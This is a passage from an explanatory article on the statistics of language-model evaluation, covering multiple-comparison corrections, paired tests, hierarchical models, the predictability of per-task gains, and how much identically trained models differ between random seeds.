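On 20 questions, this test can hardly ever support a lone peak. Suppose the 2B model gets 9 right and the 4B model gets 5, the average score from guessing, so that b − c is 4. Even in the most favourable case, b = 4 and c = 0, the probability is 0.125, the chance that four coin tosses all land the same way, so no arrangement of the answers makes the difference significant. The 100-question version, with 34 right at 2B, 22 at 1B and 26 at 4B, does little better. If the models' right answers overlap only as much as expected by chance, the probability is about 0.09 for the comparison with 1B and 0.28 for the comparison with 4B.

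Some disagreements between models come from the randomness of their answers. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 the same 18 flawed items twice. The model rejected 9 the first time and 8 the second, but it gave the same verdict on only 11. Of the other seven, it rejected four only the first time and three only the second, so McNemar's test correctly shows no significant difference between the two runs.

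Pairing usually makes a comparison more sensitive because both models tend to fail the same hard questions, and that shared difficulty cancels. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of questions needed to detect a difference 80% of the time:

N = 7.85 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) ) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' accuracies, and ρ is the correlation between their results on the same question. In 40 comparisons among five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, pairing cut the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15. But pairing helps little when one model's accuracy is near chance, because the successes of a model that is guessing don't correlate with another model's. The laboratory needs about 150 questions to distinguish a model with 40% accuracy from one that is guessing.

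With enough data, neighbouring sizes can differ clearly. *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about individual characters, compared three Qwen3.5 models in 18 combinations of task and number of worked examples. After correction for the 18 tests, the 27B model was significantly better than the 9B in 12 combinations, and the 9B was significantly better than the 2B in 14. The larger model was significantly worse in none. By contrast, *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026) found no significant difference between models with nearly equal scores, or between models of the same group or size class. Those models may still differ, because a test with low power can miss a real difference.

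### Correcting for the number of tests

The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false positive in a set of tests (the "family" is the tests, not the models). The simplest way to keep it below 5% is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With six models, each model's p-value must be below 0.0083, which requires 11 right answers out of 20. With the full grid of 120 cells, the limit is 0.0004, which requires 13 out of 20.

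This protection greatly reduces statistical power. A model with 40% accuracy gets 9 or more right 40% of the time, but 11 or more only 13% of the time and 13 or more only 2%.

Holm's method controls the same error rate as Bonferroni's and is never less powerful. It sorts the p-values of the m tests from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

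The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the reported successes. It compares the i-th smallest probability with 0.05 × i/m, finds the last one that meets its limit, and accepts everything up to that point. Suppose six models get 12, 11, 11, 10, 9 and 6 right:

| Right answers | Probability under guessing | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
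|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.0009 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 11 | 0.0039 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 11 | 0.0039 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 10 | 0.0139 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 9 | 0.0409 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 6 | 0.3828 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Three models pass under Bonferroni, four under Holm and five under Benjamini-Hochberg. Many papers report the Benjamini-Hochberg result as an adjusted probability, and *Incoherent Values?* (2026) gives the formula. For the model with 9 right answers, the adjusted probability is 0.0409 × 6/5, or 0.049, just under the limit.

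The right choice depends on what the laboratory will do with the results. If it wants a list of promising cells to retest, it can tolerate one false lead in 20, and controlling the false discovery rate makes sense. If it wants to announce that a particular size has an ability, it should use Holm's method. The two standards are the same when every model is guessing, because every reported success is then false.

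The laboratory should also decide which tests the correction will cover before seeing the scores. *Calculation and rejection diverge* applied Holm's method twice, once to all 40 of its comparisons between two prompts and once to the 28 it had planned in writing. Readers can therefore see whether a result is significant only when the correction covers the smaller set. If the laboratory runs 120 tests and mentions six, the correction must still cover all 120.

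Comparing four models in pairs takes six tests, and six independent tests would give at least one false positive 26% of the time. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and found a rate of 19%. The rate is lower than 26% because the pairs share models, so a model that does well by chance affects all three of its comparisons. With Bonferroni's correction, the rate was 4%.

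He then compared six real models with 6 to 7 billion parameters on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Of the 15 pairs of models, 5 differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons and 3 after it. One of those 3 narrowly missed significance in a second, equally defensible analysis, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033, so a ranking that depends on that difference is unreliable.

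He advises starting with a single test of whether the models differ at all. For the invented example of a lone peak (27, 22, 34, 26, 21 and 28 right out of 100), a chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.34. Six equally accurate models would produce scores at least this uneven about a third of the time, so the laboratory has no good reason to single out 2B.

None of these corrections fixes the error of treating related questions as independent. *Tacet* (2026) reanalysed a leaderboard for SWE-bench, a benchmark of software problems, and found that 6,467 of 8,911 comparisons remained significant after a Bonferroni correction when every problem was treated as independent. If the questions come in groups, the laboratory needs to use the larger standard errors described earlier before applying any of these methods.

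### Adjacent ranks on a leaderboard

A leaderboard that ranks nine models implies 36 pairwise claims. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) presents a software library for checking such claims and tries it on nine models from a table in the Llama 3 paper. Their accuracies on MMLU's 14,042 questions range from 69.4% to 89.9%. After Holm's correction over all 36 pairs, 3 of the 8 gaps between adjacent ranks were not significant: GPT-3.5 Turbo's lead over Llama 3 8B (1.3 points), Llama 3 70B's over Nemotron-4 340B (1.0), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's over GPT-4o (0.8).

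The result is less secure than it looks. Chandrahas had only the overall accuracies, so he built artificial lists of right and wrong answers to match them and compared the lists as if the models had taken separate tests. A normal approximation gives uncorrected p-values of about 0.017, 0.025 and 0.029 for the three gaps. All are below 0.05, and the smallest is just above Holm's limit of 0.0167. Chandrahas points out that a paired test would have more power. If pairing helped as much as it typically did in Kotawala's comparisons, all three gaps would be clearly significant.

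The reanalysis therefore mainly shows why it is important to publish models' answers to individual questions. Kotawala used these answers to run paired tests on the top ten models on an MMLU-Pro leaderboard. For 4 of the 9 pairs of adjacent models, the benchmark's 12,032 questions were too few to detect a gap of the observed size 80% of the time. That count rose to 6 when he accounted for the grouping of questions by subject.

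### Why the best cell looks too good

If the laboratory reports the highest score in its grid, that score will usually overstate the model's ability. When every model is guessing, the highest of six scores averages 7.5 right answers out of 20 (38%), and the highest of 120 averages about 10.3 (52%).

The same inflation affects scores for real abilities. When a model with 40% accuracy passes the test, its score averages 10.1, or 51%, because failing scores are not reported. If another team repeats the test with 20 new questions, the expected score is 8, which is a fail. The replication would fail 60% of the time, even though the model has the ability.

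The remedy is to choose a cell with one set of questions and measure it with another. The laboratory can search the grid with half of its questions and report the score on the other half, or write new questions for the cells that look interesting. It doesn't have to correct the second score for the other 119 cells, as long as it reports that score whatever the result.

### Testing for a trend

Testing each size separately wastes information if the real question is whether the ability grows with size. A logistic regression uses all the sizes at once:

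log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + β₁ log₂(size)

Here p is the probability of a right answer. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, or logit, which can take any value while p stays between 0 and 1. The coefficient β₁ is the change in the log-odds each time the model doubles in size, and the null hypothesis is that β₁ is zero.

In the slow climb from the invented example, the six models get 22, 24, 26, 28, 31 and 34 right out of 100. Only the 16B model scores significantly above chance when tested alone, and that result does not survive a Bonferroni correction for six tests. The estimated slope, β₁, is 0.12, so the odds of a right answer rise by about 13% with each doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from 1% to 25%. A family with no trend would produce a slope at least this far from zero 2.6% of the time. For the lone peak, the estimated slope is almost zero.

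This extra power comes from assuming that the log-odds change linearly with the logarithm of size. If accuracy stays at chance up to 8B and then jumps, the slope will be positive but the line will fit none of the models well. If accuracy rises and then falls, the slope may be zero even though size matters. The simple version also treats all 600 answers as independent, although they come from six models answering the same 100 questions. Adding a term for each question's difficulty fixes this and often makes the estimate more precise, for the same reason that pairing does.

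### Pooling sizes and tasks in one model

A hierarchical model estimates the whole grid together, so that each cell borrows information from the others. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, developed a framework of this kind at the UK AI Security Institute, for evaluations with few data points. They applied it to models, subject areas and benchmarks, and the same approach can handle sizes and tasks:

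log( p / (1 − p) ) = μ + β log₂(size) + u(size) + v(task) + w(size, task)

The number of correct answers in each cell follows a binomial distribution with probability p. The term u allows a model size to do better or worse across all tasks than the line predicts, v accounts for some tasks being easier than others, and w covers variation specific to one cell. A real lone peak on a single task would appear in w, while a badly trained 4B model would appear in u.

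Each term adds an assumption. The u values are assumed to come independently from a bell curve centred on zero, so being above the line at 2B doesn't help predict the result at 4B. With only six sizes, the width of this curve is hard to estimate. The v values are assumed to come from another bell curve, so the 20 tasks should be a reasonable sample of similar tasks, without a few unusual ones that would distort the curve. The formula also gives every task the same slope. The laboratory can let slopes vary, but then it must assume that they also come from a common distribution.

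The w term determines how much an isolated high score affects the estimate. Suppose a cell scores 45% on 20 questions and the rest of the model predicts 27%. The estimate will lie between the two, an effect called shrinkage. Where it lies depends on how far cells' true accuracies typically are from their predicted values. If the typical difference is 10 percentage points, the estimate is about 36%. It is 31% if the difference is 5 points and 28% if it is 2 points.

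The estimate of this spread depends on both the data and the prior, the distribution that the researcher assumes before seeing the scores. Luettgau and colleagues compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet using a prior that favours spreads of around 0.1 or less on the log-odds scale, or about 2 percentage points near chance. Their benchmarks had between 257 and 3,498 questions each, enough for the data to outweigh the prior, and they found the same differences as ordinary t-tests. With 20 questions per cell, the same prior could flatten a real peak, so the laboratory should report the result under several priors.

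The binomial distribution is also an assumption. In GAIA, a set of tasks for AI agents, Luettgau and colleagues found that models tended to either pass a task on every attempt or fail it on every attempt. A version of the statistical model that gave each task its own success rate fitted much better. Four-choice questions need a further change, because the ordinary formula allows accuracy to fall to zero. Replacing p with 0.25 + 0.75p sets the minimum at chance, but it assumes that no model does worse than guessing.

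Luettgau and colleagues write that this approach needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates everything at once. That is mostly right if the assumed distributions are close to the truth, because shrinkage pulls the extreme estimates that a search would pick out toward the rest. If the assumptions are wrong, the false positive rate can exceed 5%. The approach also assumes that isolated peaks are small or rare, which is usually sensible, but a laboratory that wants to know whether such peaks exist shouldn't let that assumption determine the answer.

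Their rule for declaring two models equal needs more caution, because it treats performance as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. A model that gets 9 of 20 right has an interval of roughly 26% to 66%. A narrow interval around 30% for a neighbouring model would fall inside that range, although the true accuracies could differ by more than 30 points.

### Do gains at one size predict gains at the next?

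Vance's *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2022, used published results for many tasks and model sizes to make a much broader argument. In BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, she checked whether those that improved most between a small model and the 7B version of Gopher also improved most between 7B and 280B. The correlation was about zero. The result was the same on MMLU and for the step from Gopher to Chinchilla. For Google's PaLM, gains from 8B to 62B explained only 4% of the variation in gains from 62B to 540B.

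Vance had expected some tasks to be easy and improve quickly throughout, which would make the correlation positive, while noise would make it negative. She thought the two effects were unlikely to cancel every time, and suggested that progress on a task might be like a share price, which tends to rise but whose next move is unpredictable.

The negative correlation from noise is easy to derive. Suppose that three models have the same true accuracy on every task, and that each score also contains an independent error with variance σ². Call the errors e₁, e₂ and e₃, from the smallest model to the largest. The two gains are

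G₁ = e₂ − e₁ and G₂ = e₃ − e₂

Each has variance 2σ². The only error they share is e₂, which has a plus sign in G₁ and a minus sign in G₂, so their covariance is −σ² and their correlation is −σ²/(2σ²) = −0.5. If the middle model scores too high on a task by chance, the first measured gain is too large and the second is too small.

A lone peak is the same pattern in a single task. The invented model family gained 12 correct answers between 1B and 2B. If that gain is pure noise, we would expect the family to lose half of it, or 6 answers, at the next size, and it actually lost 8.

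A reader pointed out to Vance that the correlation is negative among the smaller Gopher models, up to 7B, as this derivation predicts for models that score close to chance. For the larger models, Vance argued that noise could not explain the correlation, because heavy noise would have made it clearly negative. She supported this with a simulation of 60 tasks, in which a correlation of exactly zero was unusual.

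Her argument is weaker when the second step is much larger than the first. Let true gains vary between tasks with variances τ₁² and τ₂², and let their covariance be c. The correlation becomes

(c − σ²) / √( (τ₁² + 2σ²)(τ₂² + 2σ²) )

One commenter noted that Gopher models up to 7B score close to chance on MMLU, so the first gain is mostly noise and τ₁ is near zero. The jump to 280B brought large real gains that differed between tasks. With 100 questions per task, σ is about 4 points near chance. If the real gains at the second step have a standard deviation of 15 points, the expected correlation is about −0.19. With 60 independent tasks, the margin of error is about ±0.25, so a true correlation of −0.19 could easily look like zero, as could a modest positive one. The repeated findings of zero correlation are weaker evidence than they seem, because several use the same Gopher scores.

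Vance replied to the point about chance that, across all tasks, the 400M and 7B models differed by far more than luck would allow. But the average gain can be reliable even if the gains on single tasks are very unreliable, and the correlation depends on the single tasks. Other commenters blamed the percentage scale, which compresses differences near 0 and 100%. Vance repeated the Gopher analysis with log-odds and still found a correlation of zero, which makes that explanation unlikely for Gopher. However, one commenter thought that PaLM's gains looked positively correlated on the log-odds scale.

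Another commenter suggested instead that each task might follow an S-shaped curve, with a rapid climb that starts at an unpredictable size. If most climbs fit between two neighbouring models, a task's gain at one step would be little help in predicting its gain at the next. This is plausible, but it doesn't necessarily produce a correlation near zero. A task that has already jumped cannot jump again, so sharp jumps of equal height produce a negative correlation. If a third of tasks jump at the first step, another third at the second and the rest at neither, the correlation is −0.5, the same as for pure noise. It approaches zero only if very few tasks jump at one of the steps, or if some tasks climb slowly through both.

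Vance's data therefore show that a gain on one task between two models is a poor guide to the next gain. Averaging over many tasks removes much of this noise, so the data don't show that progress is unpredictable. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* makes this argument and adds that sudden jumps seem most common on narrow tasks. In Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance*, forecasts of average scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard across a tenfold increase in compute were off by an average of 6 percentage points. These forecasts succeeded, but they address a different question from Vance's, since a forecast of the average doesn't identify which tasks will improve.

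A fairer version of her test would split each task's questions in half and calculate the first gain from one half and the second from the other. The middle model's luck with particular questions would then no longer push the two gains in opposite directions. Any luck in how that model was trained still would, because both halves test the same trained model.

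## How much models of the same size differ between training runs

Suppose the invented laboratory retests its models on new questions, and the 2B model again beats the 1B and the 4B. The choice of questions probably doesn't explain the result, but chance differences in training still might. The laboratory trained only one model at each size, and a second 2B model trained the same way might not have the ability.

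Training involves at least two random choices, the model's starting weights and the order of its data, and a number called the seed determines both. Run-to-run variation is the difference between models trained identically except for the seed.

### Why more questions don't help

Miller's formula for the uncertainty of a score has one part for the choice of questions and one for the randomness of the answers. A claim about a model size needs a third part, for the training run. If the laboratory trains one model and gives it N questions with K attempts at each, the squared standard error is

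T + V/N + W/(N × K)

V and W are the question and attempt parts defined earlier, and T is the variance in true accuracy between training runs. Adding questions shrinks the two terms that contain N, but only training more models reduces the contribution of T, which falls to T/R with R runs.

Suppose that 2B models from this recipe average 30%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between runs. If we estimate that average by testing one model, with one attempt per question, the standard error is 5.0 points on 100 questions, 2.5 on 1,000 and 2.1 on 10,000, and no test of a single model can bring it below 2.

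Whether T belongs in the calculation depends on the claim. A company that wants to know what its finished model can do should leave T out, because other runs of the same recipe don't matter to that question. But "a 2B model can do this" is a claim about the recipe, so T should be included, because one trained model is only one sample of what the recipe produces, however long the test is.

Training more models doesn't remove every source of error. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, derive a similar split for image classifiers and consider the case where all runs share the same test. If a recipe happens to suit that test, all its runs score higher. More runs don't reduce this error, and the differences between runs don't reveal it, so the laboratory needs new questions as well as new runs.

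A reported "seed variance" does not always measure differences between training runs. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) reports a seed variance of less than half a point for an 8B model that handles images and text, but this figure comes from running one trained model three times. Conversely, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that studies that vary the training seed but keep the same questions miss the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

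### Hundreds of runs on counting and addition

A single number for T is a good description if runs scatter evenly around their average, but for some abilities they don't. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026, ICML) found that runs of the same size can fall into two separate groups, one that has the ability and one that lacks it.

They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on two tasks. In the counting task, the model sees two numbers and must list every number from one to the other. In the addition task, it adds long numbers, writing the digits in reverse order and using markers that show which digits belong together. The researchers then tested the models on longer problems than those in training. Counting models trained on lengths up to 30 and were tested at 60, while addition models trained on lengths up to 35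 and were tested at 40. An answer counted only if all of it was right. At each size, the researchers trained 250 counting models or 200 addition models that differed only in the random seed. They varied size by changing either the number of layers or their width.

The smallest models trained on addition all failed on the longer sums. At many of the larger sizes, the results split into a low group and a high group, so a researcher who trained one model per size could have drawn very different charts from the same training recipe. On the counting task, performance jumps suddenly with size in the runs with seed 93 but climbs in a nearly straight line in those with seed 205.

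Zhao and colleagues note that the same seed number produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes, so seed 93 does not make models improve suddenly. Each chart is a series of independent draws, and a jump appears when one draw comes from the low group and the next from the high group.

On the addition task, the most common result also rises sharply at a certain model size, while the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs mostly rise gradually. One would expect this if the runs fall into two groups, those that succeed and those that fail. An increase in the share of successful runs from 45% to 55% is enough to change the most common result from failure to success.

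Highly successful addition models first appeared abruptly, when the researchers went from two layers to three, or from the narrowest width to the next. On the counting task, single-layer models never succeeded on the longer lists at any width, though they were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on. Zhao and colleagues conclude that each task requires a minimum capacity, which is well below the size at which most runs succeed. Someone who trained only one model per size would probably overestimate that minimum.

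### When average accuracy falls with size

The counting task also produced a real reversal, in which the average accuracy of four-layer models fell over a range of widths as the models got wider, then rose again. The runs that scored above 50% kept improving on average, but there were fewer of them in that range. In an invented example, if 80% of runs succeed with 85% accuracy and the rest score zero, the average is 68%. If only 50% of runs succeed at the next size, with 90% accuracy, the average falls to 45%.

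With 250 runs per width, luck is not a good explanation for this dip, so some reversals are real effects of size, at least for one training recipe. Every width used the same learning rate, which may have suited some better than others, but this wouldn't easily explain why the widest models recovered.

### Eighty versions of a real language model

Training a large language model hundreds of times would be extremely expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started from Alibaba's existing Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then trained the whole network further on a mixture of news articles and practice questions for MMLU. They made 80 versions for each mixture they tried with the 0.5B model.

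When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 0.5B models scored close to zero because they did not give valid answers to multiple-choice questions. At 10%, the models split into two groups, one still near zero and one at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 scored around chance or better. The 1.5B models all scored around chance or better at just 10%, and split into groups at lower percentages.

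To check that the two groups at 10% were real, the researchers applied Hartigan's dip test to the models' loss on MMLU. The test measures the largest gap between the observed distribution and the closest distribution with a single peak. A gap this large would occur less than once in 1,000 times if the true distribution had one peak. The same 80 models' loss on their training data formed a single smooth peak, so training loss gave no sign that some of them had failed to learn the answer format.

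The comparison between sizes is weaker than the evidence for two groups. The 0.5B models trained for two passes over their data and the 1.5B models for five, so longer training may account for some of the larger models' reliability. The 1.5B series also used only 20 seeds per mixture.

Replacing the top layers is also an imperfect substitute for full retraining. It could understate the variation, because all 80 versions inherit their lower layers from the same original training run. It could also overstate the variation, because the models had lost a skill and received barely enough data to relearn it, and the split appeared only in mixtures near that limit. The experiment shows that versions of a real model can split into two groups on a real benchmark, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

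### What full retraining shows

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine more copies of each of five Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, which made ten complete training runs per size. Accuracy on standard benchmarks was largely stable between runs, and larger models consistently beat smaller ones on benchmarks where any of them beat chance. Two of the 50 runs were outliers, with sudden spikes in their training loss. Both were among the ten runs at 410 million parameters, so at that rate a laboratory that trained one model of that size would have a one in five chance of getting an outlier.

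The runs were less alike in their individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two models agree as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. On two benchmarks, kappa settled at about 0.5. Two runs can therefore have similar scores while answering many questions differently.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined ten Pythia runs at each of the same five sizes, but looked at individual skills. The models were almost certainly the same ones. One skill was completing a repeated string, such as following 8 with 9 when a passage counts to 9 and then starts again. Some runs at the smaller sizes never learned this. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs at each size did, though that result is compatible with a success probability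 as low as 74%.

Copies of the models saved during training suggest why runs form two groups. The probability of the right answer stayed very low for a long time and then jumped. The jump came at a different point in each run, and on average earlier in larger models. A run counts as a failure if training stops before its jump. The jumps coincided with changes in the model's attention patterns, which control what earlier words it uses. When the researchers copied the new patterns into the version saved just before the jump, they recovered most of the ability.

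These experiments used a single prompt per skill, because different prompts for the same skill can jump at different times. Averaging over many prompts, or over a benchmark that needs many skills, would smooth out such differences. This probably explains why van der Wal and colleagues found stable scores in models whose narrow skills depended on the seed. A lone peak on a narrow task is more suspect than one on a broad benchmark. The largest models in both sets of experiments had 410 million parameters, so it is unclear how large the differences are in models a thousand times bigger.

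### How often single runs show a reversal

Even if larger models are always more likely to learn a skill, single runs will often suggest otherwise. Suppose that 30% of 1B models learn it, 60% of 2B models and 80% of 4B models. The laboratory trains one of each, and its test is good enough to show with certainty which ones have the skill. There are eight possible results:

| 1B | 2B | 4B | Probability |
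|---|---|---|---|
| fails | fails | fails | 5.6% |
| fails | fails | succeeds | 22.4% |
| fails | succeeds | succeeds | 33.6% |
| succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | 14.4% |
| fails | succeeds | fails | 8.4% |
| succeeds | fails | succeeds | 9.6% |
| succeeds | succeeds | fails | 3.6% |
| succeeds | fails | fails | 2.4% |

In the last four rows, which add up to 24%, a larger model fails where a smaller one succeeded. About one laboratory in four would therefore see a reversal, including about one in 12 that would see success only at 2B. More than half (56%) would see a clean jump from failure to success and might report the size at which the ability "appears", but some would put it at 2B and others at 4B.

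If the laboratory tests 20 such skills, it should expect 1.7 lone peaks at 2B. Retesting the same models with new questions would confirm every peak, because in each case the 2B model has the skill and the models of neighbouring sizes lack it. The laboratory would need new training runs to show that the difference has little to do with size.

If the laboratory trains five models at each size and uses the majority result, reversals fall from 24% to 9% and lone peaks from 8.4% to 3.3%. Estimating the probabilities takes many more runs. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a probability of 30% from one of 60%, the laboratory would need about 40 runs at each size, and to distinguish 60% from 80%, about 80. This is why the counting and addition experiments needed hundreds of runs.

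The average and standard deviation can also be misleading when models fall into two groups. If 2B models that learn the skill score 65% and the others score 25%, the average is 49%, which is not close to any model's score. The standard deviation is about 20 points, and readers given only these two numbers can't tell that each model either has the skill or doesn't.

### How large the differences usually are

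In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021), Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues trained five sizes of BERT, an early language model, with ten pretraining seeds per size. They then fine-tuned each model (trained it further) five times on each task. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, overall accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.3 points. Yet two models that differed only in the fine-tuning seed disagreed on 7% to 9% of the questions. If we compare one small model with one large one, the questions that only the small one gets right will mostly be due to chance. After accounting for this, Zhong and colleagues still found that the largest model did worse than the smallest on at least 4% of the questions, although its overall accuracy was 10 points higher.

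Their data also bear on Vance's finding that a task's gain at one step doesn't predict its gain at the next. Averaging over 50 models per size removes most of the luck in training, but the correlation between a question's first gain and its second was still zero, partly because a question that goes from always wrong to always right has no room left to improve. Among questions on which the middle model had similar accuracy, the correlations were positive, between 0.03 and 0.33, so progress on single questions is somewhat more predictable than the plain correlation suggests.

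*The MultiBERTs* (2021) describes 25 BERT models that differ only in the random seed. One of them clearly differed from four others on a measure of gender bias. Most runs were similar and a few differed, as with the Pythia models, which had two outliers.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7B models on 210 billion tokens each, keeping the data order fixed and changing only the starting weights. They reported that the standard deviation between runs was generally well below the 95% interval for a single model. But an interval extends almost two standard errors to each side, so this comparison makes run-to-run variation look smaller than it is. Here are five of their results with both quantities as one standard deviation, in percentage points:

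| Benchmark | Questions | Between runs | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 100 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Differences between runs exceeded sampling error in five of the 14 rows in the full results, and all five tests had more than 3,500 questions. This fits the formula, since a longer test reduces only the sampling error. On short tests, some of the measured difference between runs is luck, because each run happens to get different questions right. On COPA, for example, 2.2 points is about two questions.

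These ten models scored about 26% on MMLU, barely above chance, so their scores are weak evidence of how much MMLU performance varies between runs when models can do the task. Ten runs can also be too few to include an occasional failure. If each run has a 10% chance of failing, all ten will succeed 35% of the time.

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a 1.3B model on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds and found that benchmark accuracy varied by 2 to 4 points. If these figures are the gaps between the best and worst of the eight runs, the standard deviation is roughly 0.7 to 1.4 points, similar to many of the 7B results. HellaSwag and perplexity were relatively stable. Accuracy still varied substantially when he fixed the data order and changed only the starting weights. Many papers at this scale claim that a new design improves accuracy by about 2 points, a difference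 that a lucky seed could produce.

Fixing only the starting weights or only the data order doesn't seem to reduce the variation between runs much. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in loss of 0.0082 for 300M models when both varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Each figure comes from just five runs. The explanation may be that any small disturbance early in training is enough to change how the rest of the run goes.

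### Fine-tuning can vary even more

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned several open models to reason in Greek. Accuracy hardly changed, so they spent weeks building new training datasets and interpreting small differences between them. Then they repeated one configuration of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with three seeds, and the models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured.

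The paper describes the variation between training runs as roughly twice the sampling error, which it puts at ±3.4 points. The standard deviation is 4.4 points between runs and about 1.7 from sampling, a ratio of 2.5. Three runs give only a rough estimate, and the 95% interval for the standard deviation between runs is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Even the lower end is above the 1.7 points from sampling, but the calculation assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and two scores near 76 with one at 68.7 may instead reflect an occasional failure. The low-scoring model left out the requested answer line on 41% of the questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so its low score may be at least partly due to the format of its answers. All three models learned to reason in Greek equally well.

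For a difference of Δ points between two recipes, the number of runs needed per recipe is about

R = 2 × (3.24 × s / Δ)²

Here s is the standard deviation between runs, and 3.24 gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. With an s of 4.4 points, Kirouane and Petrocheilos would have needed about 11 runs per recipe to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm an effect of 3.2 points. *What Broke & Why* (2026) makes a similar calculation for reinforcement learning, where the standard deviation was about 5 points. Detecting a gain of 5 points there takes 16 runs per recipe, and detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 99.

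Variation between training runs differs greatly by task. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents try to improve a 4B model, most standard deviations over three training seeds were between 1 and 3 points, but one was 6.9 points on code. In *Below the Noise Floor* (2026), where small models learn from larger ones, a run collapsed to 0.9% under one training method, and the standard deviation over three runs was 48.7 points. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether an initial phase of training on artificial data helps. The average gain on standard benchmarks was 1.7 to 1.9 points with all three seeds, but the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single run would have been enough to find the average gain but not to tell whether grammar improves.

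### The cost of repeating runs

Many developers consider repeated training too expensive. For this reason, *SPICE* (2026), which presents a method for training one model across several machines, reports results from a single seed per configuration. The team used its compute to search for good training settings instead. This is reasonable, since a poor learning rate can hurt results more than an unlucky seed, but it makes small differences between methods hard to interpret.

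The objection is hard to answer for the largest models, but it is much weaker for a peak in the middle of a family. Under the rule of 100 tokens per parameter, most of the invented family's compute goes to the 16B model. Four more runs at each of 1B, 2B and 4B would add about 25% to the compute needed to train the whole family once. Four more at each of 1B and 2B alone would add only 6%.

Even a few more runs can help answer the most important question, which is whether the 4B model failed by chance. If 80% of such models succeed, five new ones would all fail only 0.03% of the time. If all five do fail, the true success rate is probably below 45%, and the laboratory has some evidence that the drop from 2B is real.

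Showing that two sizes are equally good is harder. Knopov and Shvai's work was prompted by a comparison of two ways of training an image classifier, with two runs per method. Even if the methods were identical, two runs each would have given only about a 3% chance of showing that they were within the chosen margin of each other. An 80% chance would have required 12 runs per method. A laboratory that trains two models at each size and finds no significant difference has therefore learned very little about whether the sizes are equally good.

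Some groups do repeat larger runs, as with the ten 7B models from 2024. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) also uses three seeds at 7B for its main designs on web text. Others measure the variation only at their smallest size. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of cleaning web pages and trains five 400M models on each resulting dataset. The worst model trained on one dataset beat the best trained on the other, so the difference between the datasets is convincing at that size.

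Larger models may not vary between runs by the same amount as smaller ones. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) found that, in speech models, the number of runs needed to detect a particular difference fell from five to one when the training data grew from 460 to 960 hours. Variation between runs is also probably greatest near the size at which a skill becomes learnable. A small model far below that size will fail every time, and its consistent failures can't be used to predict how reliable a model near the threshold will be.

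*Signal and Noise* proposes comparing the last few saved copies of one run instead, which takes less compute. This captures fluctuations late in training, but all the copies started from the same weights, so the comparison can't show whether another seed would have put the model in the other group.

A developer that can afford only one frontier run can still find out what that model can do, which is what matters for deciding whether to release it. For predicting the next model, however, Zhao and colleagues argue that a forecast should include both the probability that a run acquires the ability and how well a successful run will perform. One run per size provides almost no information about that probability.

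## Whether a jump comes from the model or from the scoring

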